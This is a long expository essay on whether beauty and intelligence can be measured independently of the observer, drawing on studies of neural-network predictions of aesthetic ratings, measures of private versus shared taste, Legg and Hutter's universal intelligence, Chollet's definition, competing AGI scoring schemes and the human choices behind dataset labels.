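A program can learn how long a hilly block takes to walk because a clock can time each walk. No instrument measures beauty, so researchers who want to know how much it depends on the object compare pictures with people's ratings of them. A program that predicts the ratings of new pictures must be using something in the pixels, but this would not show that beauty is a property of the picture alone, because the program may have learned the raters' taste.

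### Predicting the average rating

Conwell, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *The perceptual primacy of feeling*, tested 180 neural networks that process images. Most had learned only to recognise or compare images, and none had learned specifically to predict beauty. The main results come from 72 networks that had learned to name the objects in ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs. Conwell and colleagues used these networks to predict average ratings of the 900 OASIS photographs and of a second set of 562 images, including artworks, faces, landscapes and buildings.

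A network processes a picture in layers, each of which turns the numbers from the layer before into new numbers. For every picture, the researchers multiplied each number from one layer by a weight and added up the results. They chose the weights that brought these sums as close as possible to the pictures' average ratings. This procedure is called a *linear readout*, and it leaves the network unchanged. They worked out the weights from all the pictures except one, predicted the rating of that one, and repeated this for every picture. A readout could have 5,830 weights for only 900 pictures, so countless sets of weights would fit the ratings perfectly. To choose between them, the researchers used a method with an inductive bias towards small weights.

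Beauty ratings predicted from each network's best layer had an average correlation with the real ratings of 0.75 for the 900 photographs and 0.67 for the second set. A correlation of 1 would mean that the predicted and real ratings rose and fell exactly together. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the *variance*, or spread, in the real ratings that the predictions account for, which is about 56 per cent for the 900 photographs and 45 per cent for the second set.

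Even a perfect program could not reach 100 per cent, because a picture's average depends partly on who happened to rate it. To estimate the size of this effect, Conwell and colleagues repeatedly split the raters into random halves and correlated the two halves' averages. After a correction for the smaller size of the halves, this correlation was 0.99 for the photographs and 0.86 for the second set. They then calculated how much of the *explainable variance* the networks explained:

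(correlation of predictions with ratings)² / (correlation between halves)²

For the photographs this is 0.746² / 0.989², or 57 per cent, and for the second set it is 0.671² / 0.862², or 61 per cent. The textbook correction for unreliable measurements doesn't square the denominator, and gives about 56 and 52 per cent. Either way, the networks explain more than half of the explainable variation in the average ratings. But both calculations treat differences between individual raters as noise, so it doesn't follow that the networks explain more than half of the variation in individual people's judgments.

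The networks' earlier training made a large difference. Conwell and colleagues compared each of the 72 networks with a copy that had the same design but random internal numbers, and every trained network did better than its copy. So the readout depended on what the networks had learned from other pictures. The networks did not need labels naming the objects to learn this. Across ratings of beauty, pleasantness and excitement, 22 networks trained on ImageNet's photographs without the labels did as well as networks trained with them, although people had still taken and selected the photographs.

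The best purely visual network explained 73 per cent of the explainable variance. A network trained to match 400 million pictures with their captions explained 87 per cent, but that result is harder to interpret because some of the captions probably contained phrases like "a beautiful sunset". In *Using Multimodal Deep Neural Networks to Disentangle Language from Visual Aesthetics*, Conwell, Hamblin and colleagues (2024) had programs write captions for the OASIS photographs and predicted the beauty ratings from those captions alone. The best combination of programs explained 60 per cent, compared with 83 per cent for a network that processed the pictures themselves.

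### Why the readout needs human ratings

The same networks also predicted how pleasant and how exciting people found the OASIS photographs, with average correlations of 0.66 and 0.69. A layer produces the same numbers for a picture whichever rating the researchers want to predict. They use a different weighted sum of those numbers for each rating, and only the human ratings used to set the weights determine whether a sum predicts beauty or excitement.

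Suppose everyone's taste were reversed, so that a picture now rated 6 out of 7 was rated 2, and one now rated 3 was rated 5. A readout refitted to the new ratings would have the opposite sign on every weight and would be exactly as accurate as the old one. Its accuracy therefore shows that the network's numbers contain information relevant to people's taste, but not that those numbers alone are enough to tell that taste from its opposite. A program can learn to predict average beauty ratings from labels, but this doesn't show that it could find beauty without them.

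Tang, Cunningham and Walther (2025), in *Less is more*, tested more directly whether beauty can be found without labels. They suspected that people enjoy pictures that take the visual system less energy to process. To estimate this energy without using ratings, they counted how many units in an object-recognition network became active for each of 4,914 pictures. The count's correlation with people's average enjoyment was −0.16, in the direction they expected, but it accounted for less than 3 per cent of the variation. When they used human ratings to weight each layer separately, this rose to 13 per cent.

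The weights that predict beauty also vary with the kind of picture. When Conwell and colleagues fitted a readout to landscapes in one set and tested it on landscapes in the other, the correlation was about 0.46. A readout fitted to faces had an average correlation of only 0.06 with ratings of the OASIS photographs. This is some evidence that beautiful faces and beautiful mountains share no single physical property, although a readout may also fail on new kinds of picture for more mundane reasons.

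### What the average hides

Average beauty ratings are much easier to predict than one person's ratings. When Conwell and colleagues fitted a separate readout to each person who had rated the OASIS photographs for beauty, the average correlation fell to 0.43. Individual correlations ranged from −0.08, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.67. Each readout was fitted to only about 225 ratings, which explains some of the drop. But everyone had rated about the same number of pictures, so this doesn't explain why people with more typical tastes were considerably easier to predict.

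The ratings come from *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure* (Brielmann and Pelli, 2019), for which 757 people rated how much beauty they felt from each picture. When Brielmann and Pelli split the raters into random halves, the two halves' average ratings had a correlation of 0.98, but the average correlation between two individuals was only about 0.40.

These figures are compatible because averaging cancels out disagreement. If two typical raters have a correlation of *r*, the expected correlation between the averages of two separate groups of *n* raters is

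*nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

When *r* is 0.40, the formula gives 0.57 for groups of two, 0.87 for groups of ten and 0.985 for groups of a hundred. Even if *r* were only 0.10, groups of 80 would reach 0.90. A stable average may therefore show only that there were many raters. It can still be a poor guide to individual judgments, just as a city's average shoe size is very stable but would not fit most residents.

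*Consensus and contention in beauty judgment* (Pombo, Igdalova and Pelli, 2024) reports eight pictures with average beauty ratings between 3.5 and 4 out of 7. Most people gave middling scores to a farm, a house, a bookshop and some reeds. Pictures of tacos, a bull terrier, a coral reef and an abstract painting tended to receive either high scores or low ones. A program that learned the averages perfectly would give all eight about the same score, which would poorly predict most people's ratings of pictures like the tacos.

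A program that comes closer to the average beauty rating than individual people do is a better judge than they are only if being a good judge means having average taste. The typical object-recognition network in Conwell and colleagues' survey came closer to the average than 74 per cent of individual raters did for the photographs, and closer than every rater for the second set. *Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment* (2026) also reports that AI systems' own beauty scores were closer to the human average than individual people's were, although the systems' scores were more than a point too high on a nine-point scale.

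### Shared and private taste

Two people may rate a picture differently because their tastes differ or because one of them answered carelessly. To separate these causes, the psychologist Johannes Hönekopp had people rate the same faces twice. In *Once More* (2006), he argued that experts had wrongly taken stable average ratings as proof that people share standards of attractiveness.

Suppose Ann gives two faces 6 and 2, and Ben gives them 5 and 1. Ben is stricter, but they prefer the same face. If Ben instead gives them 2 and 6, and does the same a week later, he has a different taste. If his preference has changed by the following week, the first answer was partly noise. Hönekopp's method applies this reasoning to everyone at once. It estimates V(face), which is how much the faces differ in general appeal, and V(judge × face), which is how much particular people consistently like particular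 faces more or less than the face's general appeal and their own strictness would predict. The share of private taste, which he called the *beholder index*, is

V(judge × face) / (V(judge × face) + V(face))

The formula excludes noise, so the index divides up only the stable part of people's ratings. A second version also counts differences in how strictly people rate as private taste.

In *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016) used this method with 95 women, who rated 100 men's faces and 100 abstract paintings twice, a week apart. For the women who followed their own taste, about half of the group, V(face) was 1.18 and V(judge × face) was 0.68, so private taste made up 36 per cent of the total. For paintings, the figures were 0.46 and 1.34, and the private share was 74 per cent. Counting strictness as taste raises these shares to 44 and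 79 per cent.

Carelessness doesn't explain the disagreement about paintings, because a woman's two sets of ratings had an average correlation of about 0.7 with each other, but only about 0.2 with another woman's. Leder and colleagues asked the remaining women to guess what other people would like. The correlation between their average guesses and the first group's average ratings was 0.98 for faces and 0.64 for paintings. People seem to know the common standard for faces even when they don't share it, and to have a much weaker idea of one for abstract art.

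The index also depends on which pictures researchers choose. Leder and colleagues deliberately included faces and paintings that people had liked in earlier tests and others that they hadn't. If the variance in the faces' general appeal had been half as large, the private share would have been 53 per cent instead of 36. The raters were also mostly psychology students in Vienna, so neither figure necessarily holds for other pictures or other people.

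Agreement about voices is closer to agreement about paintings than to agreement about faces. In *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic*, Bruder, Frieler and Larrouy-Maestri (2024) played 62 people recordings of 22 women singing and speaking the same material in five styles. Private taste made up 59 per cent of stable taste for speech addressed to a baby and 75 per cent for speech addressed to adults, with the other three styles in between. The researchers had expected people to agree most about lullabies, which are found in many cultures, and least about opera, but agreement was about the same for both. Every style scored at least 0.90 on Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure that rises with the number of raters, so someone who reported only that figure could have presented the same ratings as evidence of strong agreement.

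Studies that divide up taste in different ways are hard to compare. Brielmann and Pelli attribute 19 per cent of the variance in their beauty ratings to shared taste, 58 per cent to private taste and 23 per cent to noise. They got these figures by squaring correlations between ratings. But if each rating is the sum of a shared part, a private part and noise, the correlation between two people's ratings equals the shared fraction of the variance without squaring. On that simple model, about 40 per cent of the variance is shared and slightly less than half is private, so private taste is still the larger part, but not three times as large.

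Estimates of shared taste can vary greatly with the method. In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, Kramer, Mileva and Ritchie (2018) put shared taste in the attractiveness of unfamiliar faces at 37 per cent when they squared correlations and at 69 per cent when they used Hönekopp's index. On the index, the shared part was 82 per cent for judgments of age and 79 per cent for how masculine or feminine a face looked, but only 18 per cent for how much each face resembled the rater's own mother or father.

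The last result shows that a high private share can come from a two-place concept that has little to do with anyone's feelings. Whether a stranger looks like Ann's mother doesn't depend on what Ann wants or enjoys. Ann and Ben can give opposite answers and both be right, because they have different mothers. The index measures how much ratings depend on the rater, but not which facts about the rater matter.

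### Whether networks agree more about beautiful pictures

Defenders of the view that beauty is in the world have also looked for evidence in how networks arrange pictures. In *Representing Beauty*, Rusnak (2025) starts from the platonic representation hypothesis and asks whether networks converge more on beautiful images than on others. The images came from AVA, the large collection of photographs scored by people, and those scores determined which images counted as aesthetic. Rusnak compared a network called DINOv2 with each of four others, measuring how often both networks placed the same pictures closest to a given picture within each group of images. One of the four had learned almost entirely from Chinese data, and another had learned from images without any text.

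The networks agreed more on the aesthetic images than on the unaesthetic or ambiguous ones. Rusnak concludes that beauty has an objective basis and is not just a social construction, and that people bring out this basis when they make and choose images.

Rusnak tested two simpler explanations for the difference. The networks might have been trained on more pictures like the aesthetic ones, but a comparison with ImageNet suggested that the unaesthetic ones were more typical of training data. The aesthetic pictures might also have covered fewer subjects, which tends to increase agreement. Rusnak therefore kept only one picture for each type of object that a classifier recognised and added a collection of mostly Asian artworks rated by Chinese people, but the difference remained.

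These checks don't rule out that the difference comes from clarity, which people often like in photographs but which is not the same as beauty. Photographs with high scores may be sharper and better lit, with a clearer main subject. Two networks could easily disagree about what a blurred picture of a dog at dusk resembles, even if each image shows a different type of object.

Agreement about neighbours is also not a judgment of beauty. Two librarians can agree about which books belong together and still disagree about which are worth reading. A stronger test would rank new pictures by how much the networks agree about them, without using any ratings, and then check whether people find the highest-ranked pictures more beautiful.

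### What the three views predict

Readouts work on new pictures, which is strong evidence against the view that beauty depends entirely on the observer's motives and not at all on the picture. The evidence is compatible with Hume's position, because he accepted that some qualities of objects are fitted to produce certain feelings. He would expect people with different capacities for those feelings to rate the same pictures differently. Brielmann and Pelli asked their raters how much they enjoyed things like the smell of freshly cut grass. Those who reported less enjoyment gave lower beauty ratings, mainly to the pictures that others found most beautiful. This result, which Kant could also accept, supports a link between beauty and pleasure. It doesn't show that beauty depends on the observer's purposes or wants, because a capacity for pleasure is neither.

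If beauty is part of the world's structure, learners should be able to find it without human ratings, and lasting disagreements should mostly be mistakes. So far, the evidence for the first prediction is the weak correlation that Tang and colleagues found and Rusnak's indirect result. The second prediction fits faces better than abstract paintings. A defender of this view can reply that most raters are poor judges and that better ones would agree. Bruder and colleagues' study of voices gives this reply a little support. People with more musical experience and skill agreed more closely with the group about singing, though not about speech. But the correlations were only between 0.33 and 0.40, and musical people may simply have learned the same conventions.

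If beauty is instead a relation between observer and object, predictions should improve when a program has information about the observer as well as the picture. Higashi (2026), in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, tested this on ten public datasets with about 20,000 raters. For the attractiveness of faces, adding 20 of a person's ratings raised the correlation between predictions and that person's other ratings from 0.59 to 0.62. For artworks, 20 ratings raised the correlation by 0.09, and 100 ratings raised it by 0.12. In *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment* (2026), a system that interviewed people about their tastes predicted their ratings of images more accurately than other people did, and more accurately than each person's own later ratings did.

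Higashi also compared two ways people's tastes might differ. They might value the same features but give them different weights, as when Ann and Ben both prefer smooth skin but Ann cares about it more. Or they might want opposite things, as when Ann prefers abstract paintings and Ben prefers paintings of recognisable objects. Different weights were enough to explain the ratings of faces but not those of artworks, because 28 per cent of the artwork raters leaned the opposite way from the average on the scale from abstract to figurative. The average rating therefore mispredicts which kind of painting these people prefer. The share was much smaller when Higashi analysed another group's ratings of the same artworks, so it depended on who the raters were.

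This is good evidence that ratings of art depend on the viewer as well as the object, but the relational view also has to specify which response makes something beautiful. Pleasure is the obvious candidate, and average ratings of beauty and pleasantness for the OASIS photographs correlated at 0.75. Yet a picture of a tornado and a picture of fireworks both scored about 5.7 for beauty, but 2.7 and 6.0 for pleasantness. A defender of the pleasure account could answer that people enjoy looking at the tornado even though they find the tornado itself unpleasant. We can't confirm this from the ratings, because people gave each picture only one score for pleasantness.

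People on either side of the debate can also accept much of Higashi's result. Those who place beauty in the observer can say that the personal weights come from people's motives, and those who place it in the world can say that people's tastes are part of the world. Neither side can easily maintain that one function of the pixels gives everyone's rating, or that the pixels are irrelevant. The ratings also don't show whether the 28 per cent are mistaken about the paintings. To show that they are, a critic would need an independent test of good judgment, such as Hume's.

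## Whether intelligence can be measured without choosing the tasks

The mathematician Alan Turing doubted that intelligence can be judged independently of the observer, though it looks easier to test than beauty because a chess program wins or loses whether or not anyone admires its moves. In *Intelligent Machinery*, a 1948 report for the National Physical Laboratory, he called intelligence an "emotional concept" and wrote that how far people regard a thing's behaviour as intelligent is "determined as much by our own state of mind and training" as by the thing. He noted that people who can explain and predict a machine's behaviour feel little temptation to call it intelligent.

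Turing proposed an experiment and had tried a version of it himself. A judge plays chess against another person and against a "paper machine", a person following written rules in place of a computer. The judge may find it hard to tell them apart. Turing's better-known imitation game of 1950 extends the idea from chess to conversation on almost any topic. Commentators usually read the game as a test of the machine's behaviour, but it also fits the response-dependent formula that a computer is intelligent if it would seem so to an average questioner. Turing meant this only as a sufficient condition, since he thought an intelligent machine might fail the test.

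Turing's remark is most convincing as an account of when people *call* something intelligent. An engineer who understands a chess program and a neighbour who is astonished by it could disagree about whether it is intelligent, and neither would be mistaken if intelligence were only a matter of seeming intelligent. But the program beats the same opponents whichever of them is watching. The remark leaves open whether anyone could measure this ability without relying on a judge.

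### A score over every possible task

*Universal Intelligence* (Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, 2007) proposes a formula intended to measure intelligence without a judge. It starts from the idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An *agent* is anything that receives signals and chooses actions, and an *environment* is whatever responds to those actions with observations and rewards. A game, puzzle or exam becomes an environment once somebody specifies what earns a reward.

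In one example, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins the best guess is one, which is right half the time. If each coin lands heads nine times in ten, one is right only 18 per cent of the time and two is right 81 per cent of the time. An intelligent player who hasn't been told the coins are biased starts by guessing one, notices the pattern and switches to two.

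The score of an agent π adds up its results in every environment μ:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π)

- The sum runs over all environments that a computer program could describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- *V(μ, π)* is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment μ.
- *K(μ)* is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes μ.
- *2^(−K(μ))* is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.

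An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about a millionth. Complete success in one environment with a 10-bit description therefore counts as much as complete success in 1,024 environments with 20-bit descriptions.

The weights have to be unequal because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because they think intelligent agents prefer simple explanations. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 gives the same four numbers and then 58. If simple environments count for more, an agent that expects the simple pattern will do better on average.

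Some of the results match common sense. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, would score very low because it can only play chess. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions tend to bring rewards would beat it. The highest score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every environment consistent with what it has seen and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Nobody can build AIXI or calculate Υ exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. Υ could still be well defined. If it were, intelligence would not depend on an observer, because the sum includes every purpose that a program can express as rewards.

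### The choice of reference machine

The length of the shortest program, K, depends on the language it is written in, which Legg and Hutter fix by naming a *reference machine*. An environment's weight is 2^(−K), so if switching machines makes its description 30 bits shorter, its weight becomes about a billion times larger. Legg and Hutter thought the choice of machine hardly mattered, because switching changes the lengths by no more than the length of a translator.

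Hutter later helped to show how much the choice of reference machine matters. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes an environment in which an agent whose first action is to go left receives the maximum reward, and one that goes right receives nothing, ever. A reference machine can give this environment a weight of 0.999, which leaves 0.001 for all the others. Every agent that starts by going left then scores above 0.999, and every agent that starts by going right scores below 0.001, whatever else they can do.

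Another construction can keep AIXI doing nothing, or following any other behaviour that a computer could carry out. For doing nothing, it uses an environment that acts like the ordinary world as long as the agent does nothing, but cuts off all reward forever once it does anything else. If the reference machine gives this environment enough weight, AIXI will do nothing, provided that it expects at least a little reward from idleness. Because it never tries anything else, it never gets evidence that acting would not have ended its reward. A program that only predicts a sequence would recover from a bad starting assumption, because the sequence would show which predictions were wrong.

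An AIXI built on one machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when the weights come from another machine. An agent that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum on a suitable machine. Leike and Hutter call the measure "entirely subjective", though "relative" would be more accurate, since nobody's opinion affects the score once the machine is fixed.

Leike and Hutter agree that machines on which doing nothing counts as highly intelligent are unnatural, but the formula doesn't exclude them, and nobody has found a rule that does. Markus Müller tried in 2010 to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another, but the calculation has no stable answer. Another rule would require a short translator to and from some trusted machine, but someone would still have to choose that machine, and the rule might not exclude much. For example, a machine can make AIXI obey whenever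 the expected reward for obeying is more than about a thousandth of the maximum, and still run an ordinary machine's programs with only about ten extra bits. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence*, which builds on the measure, still called the choice of machine "highly nontrivial" in 2023.

Someone who picks a reference machine is therefore deciding which tasks count for most, much as someone who picks yards or feet for one axis may be deciding which point is nearer. It does not follow that idle agents are intelligent.

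### Skill for the amount of practice

François Chollet argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that nobody should try to measure intelligence without choosing the tasks. According to the No Free Lunch theorem, any two problem-solving methods do equally well on average if every conceivable problem counts the same. One method can therefore be better than another only over some range of problems, which he calls a *scope*.

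Chollet separates intelligence from skill, because developers can give a program skill through built-in knowledge or enormous amounts of data. OpenAI's program Five practised the video game Dota 2 for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beat top players. Within days of its release to the public, players who weren't champions had found reliable ways to beat it. Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system gains skill over a scope of tasks, allowing for what it knew at the start, how much experience it had and how unfamiliar the new situations are. Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge, and one needs a hundred hands to learn a card game that takes the other a million. By this definition, the faster learner is more intelligent, at least at card games.

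Chollet compares intelligence to physical fitness. Good runners tend to be good at other sports, so a general fitness score makes sense, but even the fittest person could not survive for long on Venus. Human thinking is specialised too. People are very good at finding the shortest route through a small number of points, but they are worse at finding the longest route than one of the simplest rules a computer could follow. They easily solve puzzles in two dimensions but can hardly solve them in four. Chollet considers the value of one range of tasks over another "entirely subjective", and recommends testing machines on human tasks because those are the only ones people can currently assess meaningfully.

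Once someone has fixed the scope, though, how quickly a program learns within it is not subjective. A different weakness of the definition is that people also use "intelligent" for what someone can already do. In 2024, *On a measure of intelligence*, a reply in dialogue form, expressed doubt that the everyday notion comes down to efficiency at gaining skills. Legg and Hutter had asked whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult, since the child adapts quickly but makes mistakes that an adult would avoid. Someone hiring an accountant will probably prefer the adult's existing skill to the child's ability to adapt. Chollet doesn't claim that his definition is the only correct one.

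### What counts as the agent

All these definitions assume that there is a system with a boundary and something it is trying to do. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that even this depends on choices. By *agency* they mean a system's capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal, and they give four conditions for it. A thermostat shows how each one needs a decision from whoever is describing the system:

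- *It has a boundary.* The thermostat might or might not include the heater.
- *It is the source of its actions.* The answer depends on which causes the description includes.
- *It has a goal.* Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing exactly that.
- *It adapts.* A working thermostat responds to the temperature, but the rule it follows never changes.

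A rock could likewise have the goal of rolling downhill, or of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Abel and colleagues conclude that the choice of frame is arbitrary, which seems too strong. Thinking of a working thermostat as aiming at 20 degrees helps someone predict that it will turn the heating on when a window opens, while thinking of a rock as wanting to roll adds nothing to what they could predict from gravity. As one possible way to choose a frame, Abel and colleagues mention a similar suggestion from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that people should treat a system as having goals when it is useful to do so.

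They offer no formal proof, and they leave open whether intelligence requires agency. But anyone who tests a language model has to decide what counts as part of the system. Whether to include a search engine matters, for example, because a model that can look things up may correctly answer questions that it would get wrong from memory.

### Abilities that go together

The choice of tasks would matter much less if whoever did well on one task usually did well on the others. Scott Alexander relies on this pattern in *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), arguing that intelligence exists in "the normal fuzzy way that all concepts exist", as a bundle of useful correlations. Calling the boxer Mike Tyson stronger than Alexander's grandmother means that he would beat her at lifting, wrestling, gripping and so on. There may be no answer to whether Tyson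 is stronger than Arnold Schwarzenegger, because each might win at something. Similarly, Einstein was more intelligent than a toddler, but nobody can objectively rank him against Beethoven.

If Einstein does better than a toddler on every task, his weighted average is higher whatever positive weights anyone chooses. The weights can change the order only when each person is better at something, and how often that happens depends on how closely the abilities are correlated. Alexander reports a correlation of 0.72 between verbal and maths scores on the SAT, an American university entrance exam, which is close to the 0.76 between the strength of people's grip in one hand and in the other. If the scores follow bell curves, the same student is ahead in both subjects in about three out of four random pairs, compared with one in two if there were no correlation. In the other quarter of pairs, who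 ranks higher depends on how much weight someone chooses to give each subject.

This is good evidence against the view that intelligence exists only in the motives of observers, because those motives don't make good readers good at maths. Psychologists call the factor that the tests share *g*, and they disagree about what it is. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) reviews the objection that the statistics behind *g* can't show that it is a single cause, since other causal arrangements could produce the same correlations. This objection doesn't defeat Alexander's argument, because he lists several causes himself, including schooling, health, genes and brain size, and a bundle of correlations is useful whatever produces it.

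Chollet makes a point that is harder to answer. Intelligence tests contain only tasks that people can do, and psychologists validate them by checking whether they predict things that people value, such as success at school. The correlations therefore hold for people doing human tasks, but may not hold for everything that thinks. Alexander points out that GPT-4 did better than GPT-3 on both halves of the SAT, so some of the pattern carries over to machines. But in 2025 a leading language model could fairly be described as excellent at maths and unable to store a single new memory, a combination found in people only in rare neurological cases.

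### Defining general intelligence

AI companies often say they are trying to build *artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, but the term has no agreed definition. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), AI researchers have argued about general intelligence "largely without reference" to the psychologists who already had a definition. An exception is *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which defines an AGI as an AI at least as versatile and proficient in its thinking as a well-educated adult. It scores AIs on ten broad abilities taken from the theory behind most modern intelligence tests, each worth 10 per cent of the total. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 per cent. GPT-5 earned all ten points for maths and all ten for reading and writing, but three for speed and none for storing long-term memories.

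Newer models have since replaced both, but the argument over their scores shows how much the scores depend on the method. Reynolds (2025) objects in *From Checklists to Clusters* that, under equal weights, a system with 90 per cent for speed and nothing for memory storage still gets nine points for speed. Hendrycks and colleagues concede much of this. They describe their weights as one of many possible configurations and warn that a system could score 90 per cent overall and still have a form of amnesia.

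*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) kept the weights equal and changed only how the scores are combined. An ordinary average lets strengths make up for weaknesses. A geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and takes a root, allows less of this, and a harmonic mean less still. For example, a system that scores 80 and 20 on two abilities has an average of 50 and ranks above a system that scores 45 on both. Its geometric mean is only 40, so the balanced system ranks higher on that measure.

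Fourati calculates that GPT-5 scores 58 per cent on the ordinary average, 16 on the geometric mean and 0 on the harmonic mean. The 16 also depends on how he handled zeros. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so he replaced zeros with a tiny positive number, and a number a thousand times larger would have roughly doubled GPT-5's score. He prefers to average over the whole range of methods, which gives 24 per cent. He points out that this is closer to GPT-5's results on a difficult reasoning test, but preferring a formula because it agrees with a particular test is another way of choosing the tasks.

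Researchers disagree about which abilities belong on the list. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out movement and touch because they want to measure the mind, not its sensors or limbs. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same psychological theory but gives sensing and moving half the total weight, so a program without a body could score at most 50 per cent.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues trace such disagreements to the concept of intelligence, which they call *thick* because it both describes and evaluates. They argue that every definition of AGI includes a judgment about what is worth doing. OpenAI's charter refers to "economically valuable work". Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar proposed testing whether an AI can turn $100,000 into $1 million within months, and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed testing whether it can enter an average American home and make coffee.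 A trading program might pass the first test and fail the second. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) goes further and dismisses "human-level" intelligence as a "sociological comparison" because people vary so much and there is no standard set of tasks.

These critics are right that the facts alone don't supply the list of tasks, which makes "general intelligence" value-laden. But once the tasks are chosen, the results are matters of fact, such as whether the robot made the coffee. Some comparisons also come out the same however the abilities are weighted. GPT-5 equalled or beat GPT-4 on all ten abilities, so no choice of positive weights could put GPT-4 ahead.

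*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) offers a more practical response. If the people proposing a definition take its list of abilities from an established theory, they can't change the list whenever it suits them. But they still decide how to weight and combine the scores and how to adapt human tests to machines, and they ought to disclose those decisions. This could matter a great deal if money depended on the answer. OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly considered defining AGI as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that the iPhone has also made billions without being generally intelligent.

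### Rankings of close rivals

The choice of measure matters more when comparing close rivals than when comparing generations of models. Suppose an index gives coding a quarter of the weight, as Artificial Analysis does, and divides the rest equally among three other subjects. One model scores 80 in coding and 60 in each of the others, while its rival scores 66 in all four. The rival leads by 66 to 65. If coding counted for 40 per cent and the others for 20 each, the first model would lead by 68 to 66. A software company might have good reason to prefer the second set of weights, but a law firm might not.

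Two models can also score the same on one ability and very differently overall. Hendrycks and colleagues gave four of their hundred points for avoiding *hallucination*, or making up facts. Neither GPT-4 nor GPT-5 earned any of the four, so a test of that ability alone would have scored them equally, even though GPT-5's total was more than twice GPT-4's.

Even for one ability, the ranking of models can depend on how testers score them. Testers might count a model's wrong answers, or they might take the questions it failed to answer correctly and work out how often it guessed instead of admitting that it didn't know. Suppose one model answers 950 of 1,000 questions correctly and guesses on 60 per cent of the other 50, which gives 30 wrong answers. A second model answers only 400 correctly and guesses on 10 per cent of the other 600, which gives 60. The second model has the better rate but twice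 as many wrong answers. The rate is more useful to someone who wants the model to warn them when it doesn't know an answer.

One could reasonably exclude bluffing as a failure of honesty unrelated to intelligence, but that is also a decision about what to include. None of these disagreements makes the models' abilities less real. If a program has fixed a software fault, the fault is gone whether coding counts for a quarter of an index or a tenth.

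Some abilities are also much easier to test than others. If AI improves faster on tasks with checkable answers than on open-ended ones, an index made up mostly of checkable tasks will rise faster than one made up of open-ended tasks, and both could be accurate. Testers have a practical reason to prefer checkable tasks, because a computer can verify a proof or run software cheaply and as often as they like. A person has to read and mark an essay or a business plan, and the mark will depend partly on that person's state of mind and training.

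## What human labels record

An examiner's mark on an essay becomes a label once someone uses it to train or test a program. By then, several people have usually shaped it by choosing the scale or list of categories, writing the instructions, judging the essay, and deciding what to do if raters disagreed. A training set often keeps only the final label, so a program that learns from it learns the combined effect of these decisions.

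### Choosing the categories

Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026) give an example from Mars in *Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction, not an Objective Truth*. Researchers trained a program to sort the planet's surface into 14 types of terrain, and it was right 74 per cent of the time. They then assigned the same pixels to five broader classes and trained a new program, which was right 92 per cent of the time. Högberg and colleagues argue that nobody can say which set of labels is right without knowing what the labels are for. People choosing a landing site for a rover, for example, would have to decide which distinctions they need and how much accuracy they can do without.

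Broader classes leave fewer ways to be wrong, so the higher figure doesn't mean that the second program is better at identifying Martian terrain. Suppose two of the 14 types were kinds of sand. A program that confused them would lose marks under the first scheme, but not under a second scheme that grouped both as "sand". If a rover would sink in only one kind, the program with the lower score could be more useful.

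Another example is a well-known dataset that describes mushrooms by their physical features and labels each one edible or poisonous. The labels came from a field guide to North American mushrooms. The dataset classes species of unknown edibility as poisonous. This is sensible for a forager, because eating a poisonous mushroom is much worse than throwing away a good one, but it would mislead a chemist looking for toxins. The dataset doesn't show which mushrooms were doubtful, so a program that predicts its labels perfectly has learned partly which mushrooms are poisonous and partly where the experts were unsure.

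Högberg and colleagues argue that different choices along the way would have produced a different dataset, so datasets aren't simply the best available representations of natural facts. They also reject treating an expert as an oracle who is always right, or as a neutral sensor, because medical experts disagree with each other and sometimes with their own earlier readings. The members of a crowd disagree too. More data might improve a program's performance, they say, but somebody would still have chosen what to collect and how to label it. They argue that labels can't be reliable unless all these choices are documented, even if some people complain that this is too much work.

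These replies show that every set of labels depends on choices, but not that labels are only constructions. People chose the 14 classes, but where the sand is doesn't depend on that choice. Högberg and colleagues ask whether labelling the doubtful mushrooms as poisonous introduced errors, which it could have done only if some of those mushrooms were safe to eat.

### ImageNet's labels for people

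For some categories of people, there is much less for a labeller to get right or wrong. The full ImageNet collection has over 14 million images in more than 20,000 categories. Crawford and Paglen examined it in *Excavating AI* when it was ten years old. Its makers took their categories from the nouns in WordNet, a database of English words begun at Princeton University in the 1980s. They gathered pictures from the internet and paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to sort them, at an average of 50 images a minute. The workers had to confirm whether a given concept was present in each picture, according to Högberg and colleagues, so they could reject a picture but not the category.

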